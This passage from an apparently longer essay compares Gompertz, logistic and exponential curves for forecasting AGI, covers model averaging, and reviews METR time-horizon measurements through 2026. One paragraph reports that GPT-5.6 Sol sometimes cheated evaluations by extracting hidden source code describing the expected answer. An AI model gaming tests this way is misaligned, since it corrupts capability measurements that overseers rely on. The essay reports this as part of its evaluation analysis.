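Ab / (1 + (bB − 1) exp(−bn)).

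When bB is greater than 1, this is a logistic curve with a ceiling of Ab. The hazard rate for any given h keeps growing exponentially, but every year without AGI is evidence that h is low, and later years are stronger evidence because AGI was more likely to arrive in them. Eventually this evidence cancels the growth.

Suppose A = 1, B = 300, and the hazard rate has grown by 5% a year since 1956. The estimated rate rises from 0.33% to 3.5% by the end of 2026 and can never exceed 5%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2050 is 62%, compared with 6% if the hazard rate had not grown. Treating the 3.5% as certain and increasing it by 5% a year would give 80%.

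### Confusing the curve with the distribution

By "Gompertz", market researchers usually mean the growth curve, while statisticians who study survival times usually mean the distribution, so it is easy to take a formula from the wrong field.

The mistake reverses the shape of the forecast. The growth curve, read as a probability, rises quickly at first and is steepest at 37%, so most of the probability lies in a long, slow tail. The distribution's cumulative probability rises slowly at first, is steepest at a value no higher than 63%, and then quickly approaches certainty. Apart from the distribution's fixed starting date, each curve is the other turned upside down and reversed in time.

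The next table shows two forecasts that agree on a 10% chance of AGI within ten years and a 50% chance within twenty.

| Years from now | Growth curve read as a probability | Gompertz distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 81% | 98% |
| 40 | 94% | over 99.9% |

The last two rows matter a lot to anyone planning for a very late arrival. After 40 years, the growth curve still gives a 6% chance that AGI hasn't arrived, while the distribution gives almost no chance.

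The confusion is worse if the curve stands for the number of breakthroughs. A Gompertz growth curve then implies that breakthroughs will eventually stop, whereas the Gompertz distribution assumes that breakthroughs, or at least the decisive ones, become more frequent. If a count of 100 has just passed its inflection point, the Gompertz ceiling is 272, so 172 breakthroughs are still to come. If each has a 1% chance of being decisive, the chance of AGI levels off at 82%, compared with 63% for a logistic curve.

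### Testing which curve fits

A forecaster who has decided to use a growth curve still has to choose between the Gompertz and the logistic. Franses (1994), in *A Method to Select Between Gompertz and Logistic Trend Curves*, proposed a test that does not require a guess at the ceiling. Let g be the change in the logarithm of the series from one year to the next. For a Gompertz curve, log g falls in a straight line over time. For a logistic curve, it stays nearly flat and then bends downwards. Franses therefore fits the regression

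log g = δ + γt + τt²

and checks whether τ differs significantly from zero. If it does, he chooses the logistic curve, and otherwise the Gompertz.

He applied the test to two series from earlier studies. For tractors in Spain, the t-ratio of τ was −3.74, which is significant at the 5% level and supports the logistic curve. For the stock of cars in the Netherlands, it was 1.03, so he kept the Gompertz curve. In a small simulation, the test nearly always detected a logistic curve when there was one.

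The test chooses the Gompertz curve by default, so it will tend to favour that curve when a series is short or noisy, even if the data provide little evidence either way. The test also needs data that cover the bend. For a logistic curve, log g is almost flat before the bend and falls in a straight line well after it, and τ is close to zero in both cases. This is a serious limitation for AI because most of the series that interest forecasters are still growing fast. The test also cannot use a year in which the series falls or stays the same, because log g is undefined for that year.

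Later tests use similar ideas. *A simple selection test between the Gompertz and Logistic growth models* (Nguimkeu, 2014) combines both models in one linear regression and tests which terms it needs. Franses (2002) checks whether a fitted curve's errors are correlated from year to year, which can also help in choosing between the two curves. He found that modelling the errors better can improve forecasts substantially, which would matter for running totals of AI systems because their errors are correlated.

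### How well Gompertz curves forecast

The Dutch car data show that a curve can pass such a test and still forecast badly. In *The Gompertz Curve*, Franses fitted the curve to data from 1965 to 1989 and estimated a ceiling of about 6.2 million cars. He also calculated the ceiling separately from each year's data, and all 25 estimates lay between 6.0 and 6.4 million, which he took as a sign of stability. His central forecast for 2010 was 6.1 million, but the Netherlands passed 6.2 million cars around 2000 and had about 7.6 million in 2010.

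From 1987 to 1989 the stock of cars grew by 2.3% to 3.4% a year, faster than the fitted curve's 1.5% to 1.9%, and the estimated ceiling rose each year. Both were signs that the ceiling might be too low. The 25 estimates agreed closely partly because they all used the same fitted values of B and c. Similar agreement could easily give false reassurance to a forecaster working from a list of AI breakthroughs.

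Meade and Islam (1995), in *Forecasting with growth curves*, tested 17 models on 25 series of telephone ownership from 15 countries. They fitted each model to 20 years of data and compared its forecasts with data from the next 10 or 11 years. The Gompertz curve, the simple logistic and a "local" version of the logistic did significantly better than more elaborate models such as the extended logistic. This result gives little reason to prefer the Gompertz curve to the simple logistic, or the reverse.

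In *Technological Forecasting* (1998), Meade and Islam sorted 29 models into three classes by when the inflection point comes. Using simulated data, for which they knew the true model, they found it easier to identify the right class than the best model. They therefore suggested combining forecasts from several models, and the combinations tended to do better than the individual models. For AI, this would mean averaging a Gompertz forecast with a logistic one when the data don't show which model fits better. But averaging can't correct an error that all the models share, such as missing the start of a new wave.

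*Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, a 2001 review by Meade and Islam, concludes that no single model is best for every process. It also finds that simpler models tend to forecast better, and that a model's short-term forecasts are a good guide to whether it is appropriate. A forecaster could apply this last finding by fitting each curve to a breakthrough list without its most recent two or three years, then checking which curve best predicts them.

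*Technological forecasting models and their applications in capital recovery* compares six growth models on 22 historical cases from several industries and ten cases of telephone companies replacing their switching equipment. The models that fitted past data best were often not the ones that forecast best.

The Gompertz curve does not always rank near the top. *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies* (MacRae, 2018) compared four models on 25 data series for technologies in decline. The logistic curve and the Bass model, which separates independent buyers from imitators, did consistently better than the Gompertz. Over short horizons, a straight line through the last three data points matched or beat the best methods in the study.

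Nearly all this evidence is about adoption, where the number of households or customers sets a natural limit. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012) looks at performance instead, which is closer to what AI forecasters want to predict. It covers 25 technologies in six markets and compares eight models, including the Gompertz curve, with a "Step And Wait" model in which performance jumps and then stays flat for a while. The step model predicted better than the Gompertz curve. If AI capability also advances in jumps, a smooth logistic or Gompertz curve may give the wrong date even when it gets the general direction right.

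### Gompertz curves in AI forecasting

Gompertz growth curves seem to be rare in AI forecasting, and no well-known forecast of AGI uses one. The existing examples are about the spread of AI and robots.

In *When will androids outnumber humans?*, Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) compare several models of the number of humanoid robots. There is no global count, so they built a scenario that rises from ten thousand robots in 2025 to a billion in 2050 and took the timing in between from a US projection by Morgan Stanley. On a logarithmic scale, the Gompertz curve has a typical error of 0.194, compared with 0.465 for the logistic and 1.977 for an exponential. Their own four-parameter equation fits better than all three.

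But the data in this comparison are a forecast, so the good fit shows only that Morgan Stanley's analysts expect growth of roughly this shape. They project that the number of robots will more than triple every two years in the early 2030s but grow by only about a fifth between 2048 and 2050. Growth is fastest around 2047, when there are about 720 million robots worldwide. If that is the inflection point, the ceiling is about 1.4 billion on a logistic curve and about 2 billion on a Gompertz curve.

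*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) fits Gompertz curves to the adoption of various technologies and finds the highest growth constant, c, for language models. A high c means that adoption is fast, but also that proportional growth declines fast, so the curve levels off early. Language models have been in wide use for only a few years, too short a time to estimate a slowdown with much confidence.

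Most studies of AI capability have not used Gompertz curves. Ge and colleagues fit logistic, exponential and more flexible curves to METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete, but not a Gompertz curve. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR used an exponential because it fit well with only two parameters, and noted that the early part of a logistic curve would look much the same.

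A Gompertz curve would be easier to rule out, because its growth rate falls from the start. Suppose the task length doubled about every seven months for six years, and its growth rate fell by no more than a fifth over that period. The growth rate would then be falling by less than 4% a year, which implies a Gompertz ceiling more than a trillion times the current level. If the ceiling were nearby, growth would already have slowed visibly.

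Jin and colleagues mention the Gompertz function as a variant of the logistic used for tumours, but they don't include it among the five models they compare. Including it could have changed their forecast. A Gompertz curve that matches their third wave's level, growth rate and slowdown in 2023 has a ceiling of about 2,800 systems instead of 1,665. It adds about 1,450 systems by 2040, compared with about 930 in their model. If each system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being decisive, the chance of AGI by 2040 rises from 60% to about 77%. This calculation matches the two curves only in 2023, so a Gompertz curve fitted to the whole wave could have a different ceiling.

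## Why the same history gives different probabilities

An invented example can separate choices that a real forecast mixes together. Suppose a field has had 20 breakthroughs and now has 2 a year. Six forecasters accept both numbers, but each extends them with a different curve to estimate the chance of AGI within 20 years. Their estimates range from 0.06% to nearly 100%, depending on the curve and on how they convert it into a probability.

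### Six curves through the same point

If there have been 20 breakthroughs so far and 2 new ones happen each year, the total is growing by 10% a year. The first forecaster assumes that the rate stays at 2 a year and expects 40 more breakthroughs in 20 years. The second assumes that the total keeps growing continuously at 10% a year, so it reaches 20 × exp(0.1 × 20) = 147.8, which means 127.8 new breakthroughs.

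The other four use S-shaped curves with a ceiling of 60 or 200. They first have to find the growth parameter that gives the curve the right slope today. For a logistic curve with a ceiling of 60, r × 20 × (1 − 20/60) must equal 2, so r is 0.15. The remaining 40 breakthroughs are twice the current total, so the total after 20 years is

60 / (1 + 2 × exp(−0.15 × 20)) = 54.6,

or 34.6 new breakthroughs. With a ceiling of 200, r is 0.111 and the curve adds 81.2.

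For a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 60, c × 20 × ln(60/20) must equal 2, so c is 0.091. The total after 20 years is

60 × exp(−ln 3 × exp(−0.091 × 20)) = 50.2,

or 30.2 new breakthroughs. With a ceiling of 200, c is 0.043 and the curve adds 56.1.

The forecasters then convert these numbers into a chance of AGI. If each breakthrough has a 2% chance of being decisive and m breakthroughs are expected, the chance of AGI is 1 − exp(−0.02m). If AGI instead requires 50 more breakthroughs, for a total of 70, the chance is the Poisson probability of at least 50 events when m are expected.

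| Curve | New breakthroughs expected in 20 years | Chance of AGI if each has a 2% chance of being decisive | Chance of AGI if it requires 50 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 40 | 55% | 7% |
| Exponential | 127.8 | 92% | nearly 100% |
| Logistic, ceiling 60 | 34.6 | 50% | 0.8% |
| Logistic, ceiling 200 | 81.2 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Gompertz, ceiling 60 | 30.2 | 45% | 0.06% |
| Gompertz, ceiling 200 | 56.1 | 67% | 81% |

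The Gompertz curve gives lower numbers here than the logistic because the forecasters choose the ceiling beforehand instead of estimating it from the data.

Growth parameters from different curve families are not interchangeable. With a ceiling of 60, the logistic r is 0.15 and the Gompertz c is 0.091, yet both curves grow by 10% a year today. *A Symmetry-based Framework for Model Selection of Coral Reef Population Growth Models* (2023) reports timescales of 712, 400 and 259 days for Gompertz, logistic and Richards fits to the same coral reef. A forecaster who put a growth parameter from a logistic study into a Gompertz equation would get the speed wrong even if the original study was sound.

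### Ceiling, threshold, rule and horizon

Raising the ceiling from 60 to 200 adds 47 breakthroughs to the logistic forecast and 26 to the Gompertz forecast. Switching from the logistic to the Gompertz curve lowers the forecast by 4 breakthroughs when the ceiling is 60 and by 25 when it is 200, so the choice of curve matters mainly when the ceiling is high.

If AGI requires a fixed number of breakthroughs, the ceiling matters most when it is close to that number. With a ceiling of 60, the expected number of further breakthroughs never exceeds 40, so the chance of getting 50 more is only 7%, even in unlimited time. This chance is above zero because the Poisson model treats 60 as the expected final total, and the actual total can be higher. If only 60 breakthroughs existed to be found, the chance would be zero. The eventual chance rises to 52% with a ceiling of 70 and 92% with a ceiling of 80,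 so a forecaster would need to know the ceiling precisely to choose between these answers.

Which curves give similar answers depends on how many more breakthroughs AGI needs. If it needed only 25, all six curves would give at least an 85% chance of AGI within 20 years. If it needed 100, the exponential would give over 99% and every other curve 2% or less.

If each breakthrough has a fixed chance of being the decisive one, the forecast is less sensitive to the curve. The six probabilities then range from 45% to 92%, because even the slowest curve adds 30 breakthroughs. But the ceiling still limits the chance of AGI, which in unlimited time approaches 55% with a ceiling of 60 and 97% with a ceiling of 200.

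The time horizon matters too. The next table keeps the 2% chance per breakthrough and changes only the number of years.

| Curve | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 18% | 33% | 55% | 80% |
| Exponential | 23% | 50% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Logistic, ceiling 60 | 20% | 35% | 50% | 55% |
| Logistic, ceiling 200 | 22% | 46% | 80% | 96% |
| Gompertz, ceiling 60 | 18% | 31% | 45% | 54% |
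| Gompertz, ceiling 200 | 20% | 39% | 67% | 90% |

Over five years, the choice of curve hardly matters, and a forecaster would do better to spend the time on the 2% figure. Over 40 years, the two curves with a ceiling of 60 give little more than even odds of AGI, while AGI is practically certain under the exponential. The logistic with a ceiling of 60 gives a higher probability than the constant rate at ten years but a much lower one at 40.

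Forecasters also have to decide whether the total number of breakthroughs levels off, as in the table, or the number per year. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, fits one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to the running total, and calls the resulting forecasts "dramatically different". The running total suits a company that will eventually fill its niche and fade, while the quarterly figures suit one that will last. He prefers to see Microsoft as the first kind and thinks its niche might be about half full.

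The same choice has a large effect in the invented example, even though both forecasts assume logistic growth. Suppose the yearly rate, now 2, follows a logistic curve towards a ceiling of 6 a year, and the curve also matches the total of 20 breakthroughs so far. This curve adds about 74 breakthroughs over the next 20 years, more than twice as many as the logistic curve that caps the total at 60. The chance of AGI in that period is then 77% if each breakthrough has a 2% chance of being decisive, and over 99% if AGI requires 50 more breakthroughs.

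### Why early data hardly constrain the ceiling

All four S-curves in the table have not yet reached their inflection points. Ten years ago, the expected total was 7.4 on the exponential curve, 7.1 on the logistic curve with a ceiling of 200, and 6.0 on the logistic curve with a ceiling of 60. The actual count would typically differ from the expected total by about two through chance alone, so six or seven breakthroughs by that date would fit all three curves.

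In the logistic equation, the ceiling K appears only in the factor 1 − N/K. With a ceiling of 200, this factor falls from 1 to 0.9 over the field's whole history, and proportional growth slows from 11.1% to 10% a year. An estimate of the average growth rate from twenty breakthroughs has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, twice the size of the slowdown that would indicate the ceiling.

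The Poisson likelihood turns this into odds. If the true curve is the logistic with a ceiling of 60, and the forecaster already knows the current total and rate, the dates of the 20 breakthroughs will typically favour the true ceiling over a ceiling of 200 by about 1.4 to 1, and over endless exponential growth by about 1.7 to 1. The forecaster would need about 180 breakthroughs from a field at the same stage of growth to reach typical odds of 20 to 1 between the two ceilings.

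Far below its ceiling K, a logistic curve is almost exactly K × exp(r(t − m)), where r is the growth rate and m is the midpoint. Doubling K and moving m later by ln 2 / r years leaves this expression unchanged. If r is 0.15 per year, that shift is about 4.6 years. More data from the early part of the curve sharpen the estimate of r but do little to separate K from m.

Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, tested this with simulated data. He used a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, a midpoint at time 0 and a growth rate of 1, picked 16 random times and added errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. He had a standard program estimate the ceiling, and planned to repeat the process 1,000 times for each period.

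| Period covered by the data | Height of the true curve at the end | Range of estimated ceilings |
|---|---|---|
| −5 to −2 | 12% of the ceiling | the program found no solution |
| −5 to 0 | 50% | the program found no solution |
| −5 to 2 | 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| −5 to 3 | 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

Even when the curve had reached 88% of its ceiling, some estimates were 70% too high. Adding more points did not help the program find a solution for the two shorter periods. A commenter on Cook's post tried a Bayesian fit with 10,000 points from the early part of the curve. It estimated the growth rate well but left the ceiling and midpoint poorly determined.

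Real forecasts are harder than this test because Cook assumed the forecaster knows the curve is logistic. In the invented example with a ceiling of 60, the total would reach 88% of the ceiling about 18 years from now. By the time the data gave even a rough estimate of the ceiling, most of the 20-year forecast period would be over.

The same data can be good for estimating one parameter and poor for another. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) fits logistic models to synthetic data from different stages of growth. Data from the early and middle stages give a tighter confidence region for the growth rate and starting level than the same number of points spread over the whole curve, but they leave an extremely wide region for the ceiling. A forecaster could therefore have a precise estimate of how fast breakthroughs have been accelerating and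 almost no information about where they will level off.

A curve that fits past data closely can still give unreliable forecasts. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* fits logistic curves to French COVID-19 cases from March 2020, using different starting and ending dates. Every fit has an R² above 0.99, but the extrapolations are highly sensitive to the last data point. Leaving out the earliest days changes the fits less than leaving out the most recent ones. This is a problem for forecasts based on lists of breakthroughs, because historians are most likely to revise the latest entries.

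Simulations give more optimistic results. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Modis ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data and published tables of the errors. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point has an error of less than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. In his 2007 article, Modis gives a confidence of 95% for roughly the same case.

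These tables conflict with Cook's results less than they seem to, because errors of 10% of each value are much smaller than Cook's at the start of the curve, where the values are close to zero. But a list of breakthroughs rarely meets the tables' conditions. The random error in a Poisson count is about 22% at 20 breakthroughs and falls to 10% only at 100. The forecaster also needs to know that the data cover half of the curve, which depends on the ceiling. Twenty breakthroughs are a third of the way to a ceiling of 60 but only a tenth of the way to a ceiling of 200.

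A 20% error in estimating the ceiling can be too large if AGI requires a fixed number of breakthroughs. Suppose a forecaster estimates the ceiling at 70, the total that AGI requires in the example. With a 20% margin of error, the ceiling could be anywhere from 56 to 84, and the chance that the field ever produces the remaining 50 breakthroughs ranges from 2% to 97%.

The errors also tend to be underestimates. According to Modis, all fitting programs are biased towards a low ceiling, and noisier data make this worse. He compensates by running several fits with different weights on the data points and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates proved 18% too low ten years later. He replies that this error was within the expected range, which is fair, but correcting for a known bias by judgment adds another choice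 that the data do not settle. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts how official projections of solar power were also too low. Year after year, they showed its growth levelling off, but it continued.

An animated demonstration from 2020 refits an S-curve each time a new noisy point arrives. The estimated ceiling is badly wrong during early growth and still wrong during the nearly straight middle. It settles near the true value only once the points begin to level off. Its author concludes that a forecaster needs outside knowledge of the limit, such as the number of possible customers, but nobody has an equivalent number for AI breakthroughs.

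### Averaging over the curves

A forecaster who can't tell which curve is right can average over several, an approach that has worked well in other fields. Clemen's (1989) literature review, *Combining forecasts*, concluded that combining forecasts can substantially improve accuracy, and that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. The simulations in *Technological Forecasting* gave a similar result for growth curves.

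In the invented example, the simple average of the six probabilities is 65% if each breakthrough has a 2% chance of being decisive, and 48% if AGI requires 50 more breakthroughs. The 48% is the average of three probabilities of 7% or less and three of 81% or more, so none of the six forecasts is close to it. The average is still a reasonable number to bet on for someone who finds the six curves equally plausible, but it could change a lot once the ceiling becomes clearer.

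The forecaster has to average the probabilities rather than the inputs. Equal weight on logistic ceilings of 60 and 200 gives about a 50% chance of 50 more breakthroughs within 20 years. A single logistic curve with the average ceiling of 130 gives 98%, because it excludes the possibility that the ceiling is too low for AGI.

The type of average can matter just as much. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) compares the ordinary mean with the geometric mean of odds, which averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back to a probability. For predictions of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the lower prediction is 0.1% instead of 1%, the ordinary mean falls only slightly, to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. The geometric mean uses the information in extreme predictions,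 which is an advantage only if those predictions can be trusted.

The exponential curve in the example gives too extreme a probability because it treats the growth rate as known exactly. It implies odds of several hundred trillion to one that 50 more breakthroughs will arrive within 20 years. The table shows the average with and without this curve.

| Curves included | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
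|---|---|---|
| All six | 48% | 99% |
| All except the exponential | 38% | 31% |

With the geometric mean of odds, one overconfident curve outweighs the other five. The ordinary mean seems safer here because the extreme odds come from a simplification in the model, and no forecaster has evidence strong enough to justify them.

Adamczewski found that the method of averaging also made a large difference to the results of the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whereas the family of curves made very little. Each researcher had given three points, either years for set probabilities or probabilities for set years, so the curve mostly filled the gaps between them. Individual fits could still be poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The choice of family matters much more in the invented example, where the curves agree at only one point and everything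 after it is extrapolation.

Equal weights are arbitrary, so a forecaster might want to use the data to set the weights. Bayesian model averaging does this by multiplying each model's prior weight by the probability the model assigns to the data. According to *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017), this method is optimal under the strict conditions that the true model is on the list and the priors are correct.

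With a short record, the result depends mostly on the priors. If the forecaster starts with equal weights on ceilings of 60 and 200, and the 20 dates are 1.4 times as likely under the ceiling of 60, the weights become 58% and 42%. The chance of 50 more breakthroughs within 20 years is then 42%, the same as the weight on the higher ceiling, so the forecast depends on a guess about the ceiling instead of a direct guess about the probability of AGI.

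A long record causes a different problem. AI research surely follows none of the six equations exactly, a situation statisticians call "M-open". *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) explains that in this case, as data accumulate, Bayesian model averaging almost always selects the single closest model on the list. The averaged forecast then looks very certain even though every model in it is wrong. The model closest to the past record may also forecast poorly, because a curve can fit a hundred years of breakthroughs well and still have the wrong ceiling.

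Some statisticians defend the method even then. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) quotes the argument that a weighted mixture can come closer to the truth than any one model on the list. The main objection it reports is a logical one, that giving prior probabilities to models known to be false makes little sense. For AGI forecasts, a practical problem seems more serious, because a mixture of curves can only produce results between those of its members. If every curve on the list has a ceiling of 60, no set of weights will give a high chance of reaching 70.

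Stacking is an alternative that avoids the question of which model is true. It chooses the weights that make the combined models best predict data points left out of the fit. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) applies it to statistical models written by a language model, where nobody expects the true model to be among the candidates.

Stacking works when the left-out data resemble what the forecaster wants to predict. In the invented example, the six curves predict between 2.0 and 2.1 breakthroughs for next year, so one year's count cannot show which is most accurate. Over five years, they predict between 9.9 and 13.0, but chance moves the actual count by about three, so the weights would mostly reflect luck. A forecaster could set the weights by how well each type of curve predicted older technologies 20 years ahead, but would then have to assume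 that AI resembles those technologies.

### Scaling a probability by the number of years

Some forecasts assume a curve without mentioning it. To estimate the chance of AGI by 2043, an essay entered in a 2023 contest on AI forecasts started with four published forecasts for other years and scaled each probability in proportion to the number of years after 2022. For instance, Cotra's biological anchors forecast gave a 50% chance by 2040, 18 years after 2022, so the essay multiplied 50% by 21/18 and got 58% by 2043.

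This makes the cumulative probability after t years t/36, a straight line that reaches 100% after 36 years and 111% after 40. The implied hazard rate, which the essay never discusses, is 1/(36 − t). It starts at 2.8% a year, doubles by year 18 and grows without limit as year 36 approaches. With a constant hazard rate and the same 50% chance of AGI after 18 years, the chance by 2043, after 21 years, would be 1 − 0.5^(21/18), or 55%.

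Over short distances the error is small. Scaling up makes the probability too high compared with a constant hazard rate, and scaling down makes it too low. The essay also scaled down a 52% chance by 2070 from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A straight line gives 23% by 2043 (the essay has 22% because of a small mistake), while a constant hazard rate gives 27%. The essay's weighted average of the four forecasts was 24.8%, and with constant hazard rates it would have been about 26%. Its later adjustments for other considerations had a much larger effect, lowering its central estimate to 14%.

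A constant hazard rate isn't necessarily the right replacement for the straight line. The essay cites a second point from Cotra's forecast, a 15% chance by 2030. The straight line gives 22% by then, and the constant hazard rate gives 27%. A Gompertz distribution matches both of Cotra's points if the hazard rate starts at about 1.3% and grows by about 11% a year, and it gives 63% by 2043.

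## Whether AI capability growth is levelling off

Jin and colleagues' curve for notable AI systems passes its inflection point in 2024, while other forecasters extend an exponential, which has no inflection point. The early part of a growth curve reveals little about its ceiling, so older data could not settle this disagreement. Evaluators have since measured AI capability in much more detail, and some forecasts made in 2025 and early 2026 can now be checked.

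### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters most often measure AI capability with METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. The length is how long the task takes a person, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then tries every task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. For each AI model, METR fits a logistic regression, which Ge and colleagues write in this form:

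p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%.

Two horizons at different success rates are enough to recover a model's whole curve. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which makes β about 0.8. The curve gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and roughly a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task. These are averages over many tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

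This logistic curve describes one model at one time, so it does not show whether AI progress is slowing. To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means the horizon is growing exponentially, and the dispute is about whether it will keep doing so.

### The measurements so far

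The first four rows of the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The fifth comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the last from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026).

| Model and release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
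| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

In November 2026 METR published a new version with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon grew about 7.5-fold in the year after Opus 4.5.

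The estimated speed of growth depends on the period.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Growth has clearly been faster since 2023 than before. It is less clear whether the growth rate has changed since 2024. The choice of tasks alone can explain why growth looks slower in the last row than in the one above it. With METR's older tasks, the doubling time from 2024 was 109 days instead of 89, almost the same as 3.6 months.

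The two models from the first half of 2026 have almost the same horizon, but this is weak evidence of a plateau because both confidence intervals are very wide. The intervals are wide because few tasks in the January 2026 set were hard enough for these models. Only 31 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

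Cheating makes the comparison even harder. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited the test environment, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR counts such runs as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the model's horizon from 11.3 hours to more than 270.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, this moves the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by about four months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if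 METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor also does not always raise its difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) replaces METR's straight-line relationship between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the rapid rise after GPT-4 therefore required relatively little improvement in capability. This is not evidence of a recent slowdown, because leading models had passed the 2-to-30-minute range by early 2025 and their horizons kept doubling.

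### Testing the sigmoid forecast

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues made the most direct case for levelling off. They fitted a logistic (sigmoid) curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

The comparison is lopsided, as they acknowledge. They measured errors in minutes, while METR had fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. A 20% error is about one minute for GPT-4 but about 35 minutes for the latest model in their data, which has a horizon of 173 minutes. Squaring the errors makes the second count about a thousand times as much. Their fit therefore depends almost entirely on a few models from 2025, whose horizons happened to lie close to a straight line when plotted in minutes.

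Models released around the inflection point in June 2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes, so the fit implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. METR had already reported 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, although the lower end of its confidence interval was 110 minutes. The larger task set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives 310 minutes. The simple sigmoid has failed as a forecast, because the horizons of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol are more than twice this adjusted ceiling and GPT-6 Astra's is about eight times the ceiling.

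Ge and colleagues also fitted a model with two components, a language model's basic ability and its ability to reason step by step before answering. Basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and they projected that reasoning ability would do so in June 2026. The fitted model matches METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

Extending METR's seven-month doubling from the last model in their data gives a time horizon of about six hours at that date. The reasoning component could at most double afterwards, and the basic component had little growth left, so a rough calculation puts the plateau at 12 to 15 hours. A working week is well above this. The comparison isn't perfect because METR changed its tasks again in November, but the changes would have to account for a factor of about three for the forecast to hold.

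The failure does not refute the idea behind the model. Ge and colleagues expected a plateau only if no further breakthrough as large as reasoning arrived, and they offered their curve as a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast. A defender of the model could say that a third component has started to grow. But then researchers cannot use the model to date a plateau until they know how many components there will be. Jin and colleagues have the same problem with a fourth wave.

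METR rejects logistic fits because it has seen no slowdown in the growth of the time horizon and because early data cannot determine where a ceiling would be. This is a good reason to distrust any specific estimate of the ceiling, but it is not evidence that the ceiling is far away.

A more cautious argument for slowing is based on spending on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful answers. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January 2026 update, attributes the faster growth to a rapid increase in this spending. Companies can multiply a small budget quickly, but once reinforcement learning uses a large part of their computing power, spending on it can grow only as fast as their total spending on computing. The post forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The November update does not show this yet, but the forecast period has a year left.

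### Growth faster than exponential

Other forecasters think the line will bend upwards. If each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. For example, if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4/0.1 = 40 months.

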